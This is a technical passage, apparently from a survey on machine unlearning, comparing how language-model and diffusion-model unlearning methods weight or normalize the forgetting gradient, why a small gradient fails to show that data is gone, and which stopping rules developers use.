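For language models, most of the work has gone into finding better weights than NPO's. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that NPO uses the original model as a reference, which gives every answer a starting weight of 1, however well the model knows it. They found that most weights stayed near 1 through the first epoch, when general ability fell sharply.

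The reference model also makes NPO give more weight to the wrong answers. Suppose two answers now have probability 0.1, but one started at 0.9 and the other has always been at 0.1. With NPO's constant *b* set to 1, the first has a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 1, so NPO gives five times as much weight to the answer that the model never memorized. If the retrained model would also give both answers 0.1, neither probability needs to be lowered further.

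In place of the ratio to the original probability, Fan and colleagues use the average probability per token. In their method, SimNPO, an answer of *n* tokens with a geometric mean token probability of *g* has the weight

weight = (1/*n*) × 2*g*ᵇ/(1 + *g*ᵇ)

This avoids NPO's early saturation on long answers. In the 50-token example from the previous section, where NPO's weight nearly vanished, SimNPO's weight (with *b* = 1 and without the factor 1/*n*) falls only from 0.95 to 0.73, which better reflects how well the model can still produce the answer. The factor 1/*n* gives shorter answers more weight. Fan and colleagues wanted this because NPO had done worse on the shorter half of a TOFU forget set, with a forget quality of 0.58 against 0.81 on the longer half.

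On the 5% TOFU task, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO, with nearly the same general ability. Fan and colleagues also used SimNPO to make a model forget a set of BBC news articles, then compared it with a retrained model. The SimNPO model scored 2.34 on word-for-word reproduction, compared with 20.75 for the retrained model, and 44.84 on questions about the content, compared with 33.32. By these measures, the same run over-forgot the wording and under-forgot the facts, and a single weight for each answer can't correct both errors.

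The advantage that Fan and colleagues found for SimNPO over NPO doesn't hold in every set-up. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested both on the 5% task, using Llama-2-7B and a retention loss, and the ranking reversed. Forget quality was 0.052 for NPO and 0.00012 for SimNPO. SimNPO kept more of the other material, but the answers it was meant to forget were easier to extract.

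Yang and colleagues distinguish two reasons for giving a token more weight. Saturation weights favor tokens that the model has not yet forgotten enough. Importance weights favor tokens that carry the meaning, such as the names of universities in an answer about where somebody studied. To find the important tokens, the researchers labeled the TOFU answers by hand. These tokens tended to have low probabilities, so in the final method, SatImp, the token's probability *p* takes the place of the labels:

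weight = *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)

The first factor represents saturation and the second importance. The weight is small when the model is almost certain of a token, peaks at *p* = 0.83 and drops steeply as *p* falls further. Gradient ascent pushes down the token's logit with strength 1 − *p*, so the weighted push is 0.008 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.000008 at *p* = 0.1. If the retrained model would give an answer a probability of 0.1, SatImp would practically stop at about the right place, but only by coincidence, because the exponents determine where the push fades. A token that should fall to 0.001 would probably get stuck too high. Choosing the level separately for each token would require an estimate of the probability the retrained model would give that token.

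SatImp's results depend heavily on the measure. On the 5% task, it made the forgotten answers very hard to extract, scoring 0.003 compared with 0.848 for the original model and 0.109 for NPO. It also kept more of the other answers than NPO did. But its forget quality was 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, lower than the original model's 1 × 10⁻¹⁴, so on this test it resembled the retrained model even less than the original had. Yang and colleagues consider forget quality unsuitable for language models because it measures only the difference from the retrained model, but in data unlearning the developer is trying to remove that difference.

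Unlearning with a fading weight can still damage a model's other abilities. On WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, SatImp lowered biology accuracy from 64.6% to 24.7%, which is about the level of guessing. But it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 58.5% to 32.0%. With NPO, the model kept 56.1% accuracy on MMLU but still answered 52.6% of the biology questions correctly.

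### Tying the forgetting gradient to the retention gradient

Alberti and colleagues rescale the gradient instead of changing the loss. Their method, SISS, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the rest of the data. At each step, it sets the norm of the forgetting gradient to about 10% of the retention gradient's. If the retention gradient has a norm of 2, the forgetting gradient gets a norm of about 0.2, whether its original norm was 50 or 0.001.

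SISS can also save computation by using the same noisy images for both gradients. It draws them from a mixture of noisy forget-set and retain-set images and corrects the losses for the way they were drawn. The usual mixture is half and half. In the experiment on celebrity faces in which 60 steps of plain ascent ruined the model, SISS gave much better results:

| Model after 60 steps | FID | Similarity to the forgotten face |
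|---|---|---|
| Original (no steps) | 30.3 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary training on the other faces | 19.6 | 0.87 |
| SISS | 25.1 | 0.36 |
| SISS without shared noisy images | 20.1 | 0.32 |
| EraseDiff | 117.8 | 0.19 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 334.3 | 0.02 |

Alberti and colleagues measured similarity by adding noise to the original photograph, having the model remove it and comparing the result with the photograph. A model never trained on the person would still start from the noisy photograph, so the ideal score is probably not zero. Without a retrained model for comparison, we can't tell whether 0.36 is too high. FID fell below the original model's 30.3 partly because ordinary training on the other faces improves it, as the second row shows. Even so, the difference from plain ascent is large. SISS also stayed stable when the researchers removed 50 faces one after another, with a final FID of 20.3.

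A short proof explains why the ratio protects quality. In the worst case, the forgetting gradient points exactly against the retention gradient, but because it is only 10% as long, it can cancel only 10% of the progress on the retention loss. The retention loss must therefore still fall if the step is small enough. Alberti and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show the model will forget anything, and they rely on experiments to show that it does.

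The ratio protects quality, but it keeps the forgetting gradient at 10% of the retention gradient even after the concept is gone, so a step count has to end the run. If the raw gradient becomes very small, the rescaling enlarges it. In one version of SISS, the forgetting term was often so small on Stable Diffusion that the scaling factors became enormous, and the researchers had to leave that version out. The term was small because of the choice of noisy images rather than successful forgetting, but a gradient that became small through success would need the same enlargement.

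In the T-shirt experiment, SISS no longer drew any T-shirts in 30,720 samples after 300 steps, and its Inception Score was 9.2, close to the retrained model's 9.6. But the T-shirt's negative log-likelihood was 8.09, above the retrained model's 6.17, so the model had over-forgotten the T-shirt. The digits showed little visible damage, so a developer who checked only image quality would not have noticed.

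*Adaptive-λ SISS in Machine Unlearning for DDPM & VAE* (Dini and Jafari, 2025) uses a small network to adjust the mixture of noisy images at each step, based on the two losses and the two gradient norms. This probably doesn't give SISS a stopping point. Alberti and colleagues prove that the mixture leaves the expected gradient of the basic loss unchanged, and they suspect that it matters in practice because it changes how much the gradient varies between batches.

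In language models, Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, give the two gradients equal length. Their method, normalized gradient difference, divides each by its own norm and subtracts:

update direction = retention gradient / its norm − forgetting gradient / its norm

Here the forgetting gradient is the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set, and the software moves the weights against the update direction. For small steps, this doesn't raise the retention loss or lower the forget-set loss. The length of the update direction depends only on the angle between the retention and forgetting gradients, so how much the model still knows of the forget set doesn't directly affect it. The length is zero if the gradients point the same way, 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed.

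Bu and colleagues use feedback from the retention loss to set the learning rate. Every ten steps, they measure this loss at the current weights and at one point on either side along the update direction, fit a parabola through the three values, and set the learning rate to reach its lowest point. If moving in that direction can no longer improve the retention loss, the learning rate approaches zero. The run may therefore slow down by itself, but it does so because the retention loss has stopped improving, which can happen before or after the model has forgotten enough. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, they report 40% higher general ability than other methods with about the same forgetting.

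### The case for keeping the push strong

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, treat a shrinking gradient as a fault to correct. They observed that gradient norms became much smaller late in unlearning and that forgetting slowed down. To prevent this slowdown, they divide the forgetting gradient by its norm at every step.

They chose this because they want to remove dangerous abilities so thoroughly that further training can't easily bring them back. They don't test whether the result matches a retrained model. They suspect that ordinary unlearning only deactivates the parts of the network responsible for an ability. An inactive neuron passes on no signal, so the gradient on the weights around it vanishes even though those weights may still hold what the model learned. In that case, an update that shrinks with the gradient would leave the ability in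 place.

MUDMAN deals with dormant parts in three stages:

1. It periodically copies the model and trains the copy on the forget set, which may reactivate what was dormant.
2. It computes the forgetting gradient on the copy and normalizes it.
3. It applies the result to the main model, but only to weights for which forgetting and retention call for a change in the same direction.

Sondej and colleagues tested normalization on a language model with 14 million parameters by making it unlearn how to write Python. After 600 passes of unlearning and 300 of relearning, the loss on Python was 8.51 with normalization and 4.80 without it, which means that less of the ability came back with normalization. In tests with other models and tasks, normalization did not always help. The filter in MUDMAN's third stage accounted for most of its advantage over an earlier method.

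The evidence supports normalization when the goal is to make an ability hard to recover. It doesn't show that updates of constant size would bring a model close to one retrained without the unwanted data. If the gradient shrinks because the model has reached that point, normalization would push the model past it, and MUDMAN has no way to tell whether this is why the gradient shrank. Its runs end after a fixed number of passes, and in most experiments the researchers rejected any run in which the retention loss rose by more than 0.05.

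### What the optimizer does to the gradient

The optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes, can undo some of these controls. Alberti and colleagues used Adam, a very common optimizer, for all their diffusion models, and the ESD baseline from 2026 uses it too. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It then computes

step = learning rate × average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + a tiny constant)

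Multiplying all the gradients by 0.01 barely changes the size of Adam's steps. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient. Both fall to a hundredth of their original values, so the changes cancel, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.5 and one with a steady gradient of 0.005 both move by about the learning rate at each step.

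With plain gradient descent, raising ESD's multiple *k* from 1 to 3 doubles the size of the first update. With Adam, the first updates are about the same size for both values, and the learning rate sets the speed. The multiple still determines where training settles, but a more distant target takes more steps to reach. In the 2026 set-up, 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 can move a weight by only about 0.02 in total, however large the gap to the target is.

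If the gradient shrinks during a run, Adam's steps shrink too at first, because its average of squared gradients still includes the earlier, larger ones. With the usual settings, that average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, while the average of the gradients themselves covers only about the last 10. Suppose a gradient stays constant for 100 steps and then drops to a hundredth of its size. After another 100 steps, Adam's step is about 1.5% of the learning rate. After 5,000 more, the large gradients have mostly dropped out of the average, and the step has grown back to more than a third of the learning rate, although the gradient is still just as small. (This calculation leaves out random variation between batches, which makes steps smaller because gradients of opposite sign cancel in the average gradient but not in the average square.) A saturating loss can therefore slow a short run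 with Adam, but a long run may speed up again.

Adding a retention loss helps because Adam then divides the combined forgetting and retention gradient on each weight by a single number. If the forgetting gradient fades while the retention gradient doesn't, forgetting makes up a smaller share of the step. For the same reason, Adam doesn't cancel SISS's 10% ratio. However, Adam divides by a different number for each weight, which can change the overall balance between forgetting and retention. The proof that SISS protects quality covers only plain gradient descent.

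Sondej and colleagues apply normalized gradients without Adam, so normalization makes a real difference to how far the weights move in their method. Adam already provides a weaker form of normalization. A developer who wants to know how far the model moves should therefore record the change in the weights as well as the gradient norm.

### Which controls stop by themselves

Controls that depend on the model's predictions or outputs can slow or stop the updates as the model forgets. Controls that depend only on the retention gradient or on past gradients need a separate rule for when to end the run.

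| Control | What the size of the push responds to | Does it stop by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| ESD's fixed target | Gap between the prediction and the target | Yes, at a point set by the multiple |
| Noise target | Gap between the prediction and noise | Yes, when the model outputs noise for the concept |
| Margin around an anchor | Whether a generated image lies within the margin | The forgetting penalty does, once no image lies inside |
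| TILDE's threshold | Concept score above the threshold | Yes, at the reweighted mixture of images, which may still include the concept |
| SimNPO | Average token probability and answer length | No, it only slows down |
| SatImp | Current probability of each token | Almost, at a level set by the exponents |
| SISS | Size of the retention gradient | No |
| Normalized gradient difference | Angle between the two gradients, and the retention loss through the learning rate | Only if the retention loss can't improve further |
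| MUDMAN's normalization | Nothing, since the length is constant before filtering | No |
| Adam | Current gradient relative to its recent history | No |

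## Why a small gradient does not show that the concept is gone

Some of these controls stop the updates on their own. A small gradient is nearly enough to show that the concept is gone in one class of models, but not in the deep networks that generate text and images. In those networks, the gradient can be small before unlearning begins, or become small while the model still retains most of the forget set.

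### Where a small gradient does certify something

A loss is strongly convex with constant *m* if it curves upward in every direction at least as fast as a parabola with curvature *m*. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) states this as an inequality. For any two settings of the weights, *w* and *v*,

loss(*v*) ≥ loss(*w*) + gradient(*w*) · (*v* − *w*) + (*m*/2) × distance²

Such a loss has only one minimum. If it is the retention loss, including any penalty on large weights, the minimum is the retrained model. Write the inequality once from the current model to the retrained one and once in the other direction, where the gradient is zero, then add the two. The losses cancel, and what remains is

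distance to the retrained model ≤ norm of the retention gradient / *m*

If *m* = 0.5 and the norm is 0.01, the retrained model is at most 0.02 away.

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Guo, Goldstein and colleagues based a removal method for linear classifiers on this property. The method takes one step, using the loss's curvature to estimate where the minimum moves when an example is removed. They prove an upper limit on the retention gradient that remains after the step, and this limit shrinks as the training set grows.

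A small gradient norm does not show that a training example has been removed, because a model very close to one retrained without the example can still reveal it. For example, if each training example had its own weight, which was exactly zero when the example was absent, a leftover weight of 0.001 would prove that the model had been trained on that example.

Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss during the original training, large enough to hide the leftover gradient. This guarantees that, for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces one of them is within a factor of *e*^ε of the probability that retraining does, apart from a small allowance δ. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation *c* × (gradient limit)/ε, δ is 1.5 × *e*^(−*c*²/2). For ε = 1, *c* = 4 and a gradient limit of 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 and δ is about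 0.0005. The leftover gradients can add up, so ten removals may need ten times as much noise.

### Why this fails for deep networks

In a strongly convex problem, the gradients of all the examples cancel out at the original model. Removing an example leaves the remaining gradients unbalanced, so the retention gradient starts above zero and falls as unlearning proceeds. A large network, however, can fit each example almost perfectly, so the retention gradient is close to zero before unlearning begins. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) explains that when a model has more than enough weights to fit its data, minimizing the loss no longer identifies the retrained model.

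Suppose a model has two weights, the retain set requires the first to be 1, the forget set requires the second to be 1, and training starts from zero. The original model is (1, 1) and the retrained model is (1, 0). The retention loss doesn't depend on the second weight, so its gradient is zero at both points, although they are a distance of 1 apart. A slight penalty on large weights would make the loss strongly convex, for example with *m* = 0.001. The original model's retention gradient would then be about 0.001, and dividing by *m* would give the correct distance of about 1. A developer who looked only at the gradient would think the concept was gone. For a deep network there is usually no positive *m* to divide by, because the loss curves downward in some directions.

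Researchers have extended certificates to such models using methods that do not rely on a small observed gradient as the evidence. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, allow downward curvature if it is bounded in the region that training visits. They add a regularizer strong enough to outweigh that curvature, bound the remaining error and hide that error with noise. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) limits the size of the gradients or the weights and ties its guarantee to the number of iterations. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes noisy fine-tuning as the usual basis for guarantees on these models.

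### Four ways the gradient can mislead

Without a certificate, developers usually watch the gradient of the whole objective or of its forgetting term. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) describes combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set as forgetting and retraining at once. The whole gradient can be small because the forgetting and retention gradients cancel. If the forgetting gradient is (3, 4) and the retention gradient is (−3, −4), the weights stop moving even though each gradient has a norm of 5.

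The first things to log are therefore the norm of each gradient, multiplied by its coefficient in the objective, and the cosine of the angle between the gradients. If the two norms are large and equal and the cosine is near −1, the terms are deadlocked. These measurements should be taken before the gradients are rescaled by the optimizer or by a method such as MUDMAN, which makes every forgetting gradient the same length. Using the same examples each time keeps differences between batches from obscuring the trend.

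If the forgetting gradient itself is small, the loss may have saturated early. This happens to NPO on long answers, and Yin and colleagues point out that a single token can cause it, because all the tokens in an answer share one weight. Suppose one token in a ten-token answer falls to a thousandth of its original probability and the other nine don't change. With NPO's constant *b* set to 1, the weight drops to 0.002, so the gradient on the nine unchanged tokens almost disappears too. An average over the answer can hide this, but it shows up in a log of the weight and each token's probability.

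The loss can also be flat where the model is most confident. In gradient ascent, a token with probability 0.99 contributes little to the gradient, so a small gradient early in a run may mean that forgetting has barely begun. Logging the share of forget-set tokens with a probability above 0.9 and above 0.99 helps detect this. Some of these tokens will be easy words that a retrained model would also predict, so the share need not reach zero.

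Finally, the model may meet the objective only for the prompts used in training. ESD trains on the concept's name, so its gradient reaches zero once the prediction for that name matches the target, whatever the model does with other prompts. *UIPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that has lost the fact that John has diabetes but retains the facts that he injects insulin and that insulin treats diabetes.

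The researchers tested this with 12 invented people, each with ten attributes. For each attribute, they wrote a question to forget and a related question, trained Llama-2-7B on both, and ran gradient ascent for ten epochs on the questions to forget. At first the model also forgot the related answers, but this stopped toward the end of the run. It forgot the target answers more thoroughly when the researchers unlearned both kinds of question. They conclude that the model reconstructs forgotten facts by reasoning from related ones. The extra questions may also have taught the facts more firmly, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, the developer should log scores on reworded and related questions not used in the unlearning.

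### The margin cliff

The largest test of where unlearning comes to rest is the study by Yin and colleagues from July 2026. They measured the margin of the correct token, defined as

margin = log(probability of the correct token) − log(probability of the most likely other token)

If the correct token has a probability of 0.6 and its strongest competitor 0.2, the margin is 1.1. If those probabilities are 0.01 and 0.5, the margin is −3.9. Most tokens in an answer are easy to predict from the words before them, even for a model that never saw the answer. The researchers therefore measured the margin only at the position in each answer where the model's probabilities were most spread out, and averaged it over the forget set.

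They ran 14 unlearning methods on the 10% task of TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, using Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Three of the methods were based on gradient ascent or related losses, nine belonged to the NPO family, and two trained the model toward a fixed set of predictions. The models came to rest above the retrained model's margin in 41 of the 42 cases:

| Model size | Margin of the retrained model | Margins after unlearning |
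|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −4.01 | −2.33 to −0.14 |
| 3 billion | −4.17 | −1.66 to 0.36 |
| 8 billion | −4.93 | −3.62 to 2.49, and one at −5.42 |

In the smallest retrained model, the correct token was typically about 2% as likely as its strongest competitor. After unlearning, it was between 10% and 87% as likely. This ratio fell below the retrained model's in only one case, gradient ascent with a retention loss on the largest model, which had lost most of its general ability.

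Yin and colleagues call the gap a margin cliff. The gap also predicted how easily the forgotten answers came back after a little further training, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for the smallest models and 0.78 for the largest. These figures pool the 14 methods with versions the researchers modified to forget more, so part of the correlation may come from the difference between the two groups.

The cliff was much less clear on another benchmark, MUSE-News, which uses news articles. On it, 11 of 13 methods ended within 1.1 of the retrained model's margin, some above it and some below. The tendency to stop while the margin is still too high is therefore well documented for TOFU, but may not hold for other kinds of text. The margin is also an imperfect measure, because it is taken where each model is least certain, which may be at different words in the same answer.

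### The theorem and its floor

A short proof accompanies these measurements. If the correct token has probability *p*, its strongest competitor has probability at most 1 − *p*, so the margin is at least the token's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For *p* = 0.1, the margin is at least −2.2. The proof then assumes that wherever training settles, the retention loss keeps the average log-odds above some floor. If that floor is higher than the retrained model's margin, the unlearned model's margin must also be higher than the retrained model's.

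The argument depends on there being a floor below which a forgotten token's probability doesn't fall. Yin and colleagues argue that this floor exists because the forget set and the retain set share wording. In TOFU, about 44% of the two-word sequences in the forget set also occur in the retain set, so lowering the probability of a forgotten answer tends to raise the retention loss. With a saturating loss, the forgetting gradient shrinks as the token's probability falls but the retention gradient doesn't, so the two balance while the token still has some probability. The forgetting gradient doesn't shrink this way in four of the 14 methods, and for those the researchers assume the floor without deriving it.

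The assumption was unnecessary in 34 of the 42 cases, where the measured log-odds were already above the retrained model's margin. This adds less than it seems to, because direct measurements of the margins also showed which side of the reference each model was on. It confirms the inequality but does not identify its cause. The four methods without a saturating loss ended in about the same range as the others, which suggests that the pull of the retention loss matters at least as much as saturation.

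The theorem also explains why longer training may not help. At a resting point, the forgetting and retention gradients add up to zero, so more epochs of the same objective leave the model where it is. To remove more of the concept, the developer has to change the objective. This applies only to a run that has reached a resting point. A run whose step size has fallen to almost nothing also barely changes the model, but more training at a larger step size could still help.

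### Pushing past the cliff

Yin and colleagues add a loss that acts on the margin itself. When one log-probability is subtracted from another, the denominator they share cancels, so the margin is just the correct token's logit minus its strongest competitor's. A loss on this difference can keep pushing both logits however improbable the correct token has become. Their method, Margin Calibration, adds a hinge for each token:

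hinge = (1/5) × log(1 + *e*^(5 × gap))

The gap is the model's margin minus the retrained model's margin for the same token. The hinge pushes the margin down with a force of 0.99 when the gap is 1, 0.5 when it is 0 and 0.007 when it is −1. A second term penalizes changes to the model's answers on unrelated instructions. Both terms are added to the original unlearning loss for a final 80 steps, after the model has been trained with one of the 14 methods.

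To test the result, the researchers trained each model on 20 examples from the forget set and asked it about the rest. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order, from 0 to 1. These are averages over the 14 methods on the smallest model:

| Measure | Before Margin Calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L after training on 20 forgotten examples | 0.41 | 0.18 |
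| General ability on TOFU | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Gap to the retrained model's margin | about 2.8 above | 30.8 below |

The study's headline figures for general ability, 0.44 and 0.11, come from two different evaluation programs. The table compares results under a single program. Recovery fell for all 14 methods, and general ability fell for 13 of them.

The last row shows that the method overshoots the retrained model's margin by an average of 30.8. A difference that large makes the odds of the correct token against its competitor about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ times what they are in the retrained model. The results vary widely by unlearning method. One is still above the retrained model's margin, and the others are between 0.9 and 96 below it. The hinge can overshoot because it never raises the margin once it has fallen below the retrained model's, and the original unlearning loss is still being applied.

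An outsider can detect the overshoot with a membership test, which estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance. Margin Calibration moved the average score of a loss-based test from 0.85 to 0.17. An attacker who reverses the test's answers turns 0.17 into 0.83, so the forgotten texts stood out almost as clearly as before, this time because the model gave them unusually low probabilities. When asked for an author's name, one of the models produced only a string of question marks and apostrophes.

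Some models also lost broader knowledge. On MMLU, three of the 14 smallest models fell from about 47% to between 26% and 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the larger models were barely affected, but one method's 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 67% to 24%. Stopping earlier didn't reliably prevent harm. When the researchers ended the final stage as soon as the gap reached 2, 5 or 10 below the reference, the model unlearned with ascent and a retention loss had no general ability on TOFU, compared with a score of 0.11 after the full 80 steps. The harm to that model probably depended more on which tokens the hinge acted on than on how long it acted.

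The hinge also has limited practical use because it needs the margins of a retrained model, and a developer who has one can release it instead of unlearning. Yin and colleagues also tried a version that takes its margins from the original model. ROUGE-L after relearning was 0.20, nearly as good as with the retrained model's margins, but average general ability fell further, to 0.07.

### Saturation at memorized tokens

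The margin study concerns a gradient that shrinks once a token has become improbable. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, October 2026) describes a gradient that shrinks while the model is still almost certain of the token. It covers masked diffusion language models, which start from an all-mask answer and fill in tokens over several steps, using the context on both sides.

An earlier unlearning method for these models, MDU, uses the original model's predictions with the question hidden as an anchor. Training moves the model's predictions for the full question toward the anchor. The distance between them is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. It has two directions, depending on which set supplies the weights in the average:

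- Model-weighted: the sum over tokens of model probability × log(model probability / anchor probability). MDU uses this one.
- Anchor-weighted: the sum over tokens of anchor probability × log(anchor probability / model probability).

Both are zero only when the model matches the anchor, so they have the same target. Their gradients are very different on the way there. If the model gives the memorized token probability *q* and the anchor gives it *p*, the derivatives with respect to the token's logit are

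model-weighted: *q* × (log(*q*/*p*) − divergence)

anchor-weighted: *q* − *p*

When *q* is close to 1, the memorized token dominates the model-weighted average, so the divergence is almost equal to log(*q*/*p*) and the bracket almost vanishes. The anchor-weighted derivative is close to 1 − *p*. Garber and Tirer calculated both for an anchor that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 126,464 tokens:

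| Probability of the memorized token | Model-weighted push | Anchor-weighted push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.019 | 0.999 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 0.9999 |

The model-weighted divergence gives the larger of the two gradients below a probability of about 0.93. Above that, its gradient drops steeply even though the divergence is near its maximum. A developer who logged the loss along with the gradient would notice the problem, because a high loss means that unlearning has not succeeded, even when the gradient is tiny.

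Most memorized tokens start in this flat region. Garber and Tirer trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on TOFU and checked 7,211 token positions in the forget set. They then unlearned with each direction, keeping all other settings the same:

| Epoch | Model-weighted: share above 0.9 | Share above 0.99 | Anchor-weighted: share above 0.9 | Share above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
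| 0 | 92.2% | 77.2% | 92.2% | 77.2% |
| 1 | 90.2% | 75.0% | 50.1% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 55.8% | 15.9% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 46.3% | 29.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 36.0% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 35.5% | 18.8% | 8.5% | 0.9% |

The model-weighted run made very little progress in the first epoch, then improved but leveled off with more than a third of the tokens still above 0.9. Garber and Tirer write that more epochs don't close the gap, and suspect that the network's non-convex loss is the cause. Their schedule also shrinks the step size to nearly zero by the end of a run, which would flatten both curves. Both runs used this schedule, so it can't explain why they flattened at such different levels, but a longer run at a higher step size might have brought the model-weighted curve lower.

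The optimizer was a form of Adam, which enlarges small gradients, but this didn't make up for the memorized tokens' small gradients. Adam rescales the combined gradient of all the tokens in a batch, so tokens with tiny gradients still contribute almost nothing to the direction of the step.

### When fading helps and when it hurts

When the unlearning gradient shrinks on tokens that are already improbable, the model is protected from the collapse that gradient ascent causes, but the smaller gradient can also contribute to under-forgetting, which leaves the answers easy to recover. Margin Calibration restored the gradient on improbable tokens and made recovery harder, but it also reduced general ability and caused a large overshoot.

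A small gradient on memorized tokens only delays unlearning, because a model that still gives an answer a probability of 0.99 is in no danger of over-forgetting it. Switching to the anchor-weighted direction, with no other change, lowered LLaDA's ROUGE-L on the forget set from 0.113 to 0.031 and raised it on the retain set from 0.467 to 0.644. Dream, a second masked diffusion model, also improved on both sets, although its score on questions about world facts fell from 0.67 to 0.46.

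The anchor-weighted gradient, *q* − *p*, has the form of the ideal push described earlier, but the anchor determines whether it stops in the right place. UNDIAL, one of the 14 methods in the margin study, has a gradient of the same form, and its anchor is a flattened version of the original model's predictions. The flattened predictions still favored the correct answers too much, so UNDIAL ended with the highest margin of any method on the smallest model, −0.14 compared with −4.01 for the retrained model.

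Garber and Tirer's method may have the opposite problem. MDU's anchor can still be influenced by unmasked parts of the answer, so their full method hides both the question and the whole answer from the anchor. The resulting models gave an empty answer to 72% of the forget-set questions with LLaDA and 99% with Dream, and their forget scores stayed near zero when the questions were reworded. Garber and Tirer consider an empty answer the safest outcome because it can't leak or invent anything. But a model retrained without the forget set would probably guess, so for data unlearning this looks like over-forgetting. With either this anchor or UNDIAL's, a gradient near zero shows only that the model matches the anchor on the training questions.

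## Rules for deciding when to stop

A small gradient doesn't show that unlearning has finished, so the developer needs a stopping rule that ends the run when a measurement reaches a threshold. The measurement can be as simple as a step count, or it can be a comparison with a model that was never trained on the forget set.

### Fixed step counts

The simplest rule ends the run after a fixed number of steps, regardless of the model's state. Most of the experiments described so far used this rule. It transfers badly to new forget sets, partly because the best stopping time for gradient ascent varies from case to case.

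Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* that there was no set heuristic for the number of steps. They trained a 220-million-parameter translation model on English-German sentence pairs, then used gradient ascent to remove some of its training examples. Examples unlike the rest of the data took more steps to forget but hardly affected translation quality, whereas removing typical examples lowered it quickly. A step count tuned on unusual examples would therefore be too high for typical ones.

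*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) found that the right stopping point also depends on how often a fact appeared in the training data. The researchers trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group appearing ten times as often as the others, and then unlearned questions about where people worked. After 20 epochs of gradient ascent, the smallest model scored below 20% on these questions for both frequent and rare biographies. But when it had to complete a biography, it scored about 20 points higher on the frequent ones than on the rare ones. The rarer facts had disappeared faster, and this difference wasn't visible in the question scores. The researchers found the same effect of frequency in OLMo-7B, an open model, using facts such as capital cities and who wrote a book.

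The number of unlearning steps needed also depends on the order of training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained five language models on the same four datasets, changing only when each model learned to refuse unsafe requests. They then unlearned the refusals for one epoch. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 7.9 if the refusals had come first in training, but by only 0.18 if they had come last. Refusals learned last were the slowest to disappear in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method. A developer who doesn't know a model's training history can't adjust the step count to account for the order.

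### Scores on unseen data

Instead of counting steps, a developer can measure how well the model does on the forget set and stop when it does no better than on data it never saw. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed an early rule of this kind, with two measurements:

- Extraction likelihood: cut the text after each token in turn and let the model continue from there. Calculate the share of *n*-token sequences in the continuation that also occur in the rest of the real text, and average over the cuts.
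- Memorization accuracy: the share of positions at which the model's most probable next token is the correct one.

A text counts as forgotten when both scores are no higher than their averages on text outside the training data. For example, if the model correctly predicts 30% of the tokens in unseen text, memorization accuracy must fall to 30% or less.

This average can be wrong for a particular text. A retrained model would still predict much of a standard software license, so 30% may be too strict. For an email of 100 tokens, 30% may be too lenient, because the model could still predict all ten tokens of a phone number. The rule also has no lower limit, so a model that produces only gibberish passes.

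Both scores depend on exact wording, so they can miss an answer that survives in a different wording. In later work, Yu, He and colleagues taught a language model two wordings of the same unsafe answers and then made it unlearn one of them. They tried six orders of training, and in four of them only the unlearned wording became improbable.

A forget-set error that is too high can also expose the removed items to a membership test, as happened with Margin Calibration. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a rewinding step to SCRUB, an unlearning method for image classifiers. SCRUB alternates between moving the model's predictions away from the original ones on the forget set and restoring them on the retain set. It saves a copy of the model, or checkpoint, after every epoch. At the end, the developer measures the final model's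 error on held-out images with the same mix of classes as the forget set, and goes back to the checkpoint whose forget-set error is closest to it. If the held-out error is 12% and the checkpoints have forget-set errors of 3%, 9%, 13% and 40%, the developer keeps the third.

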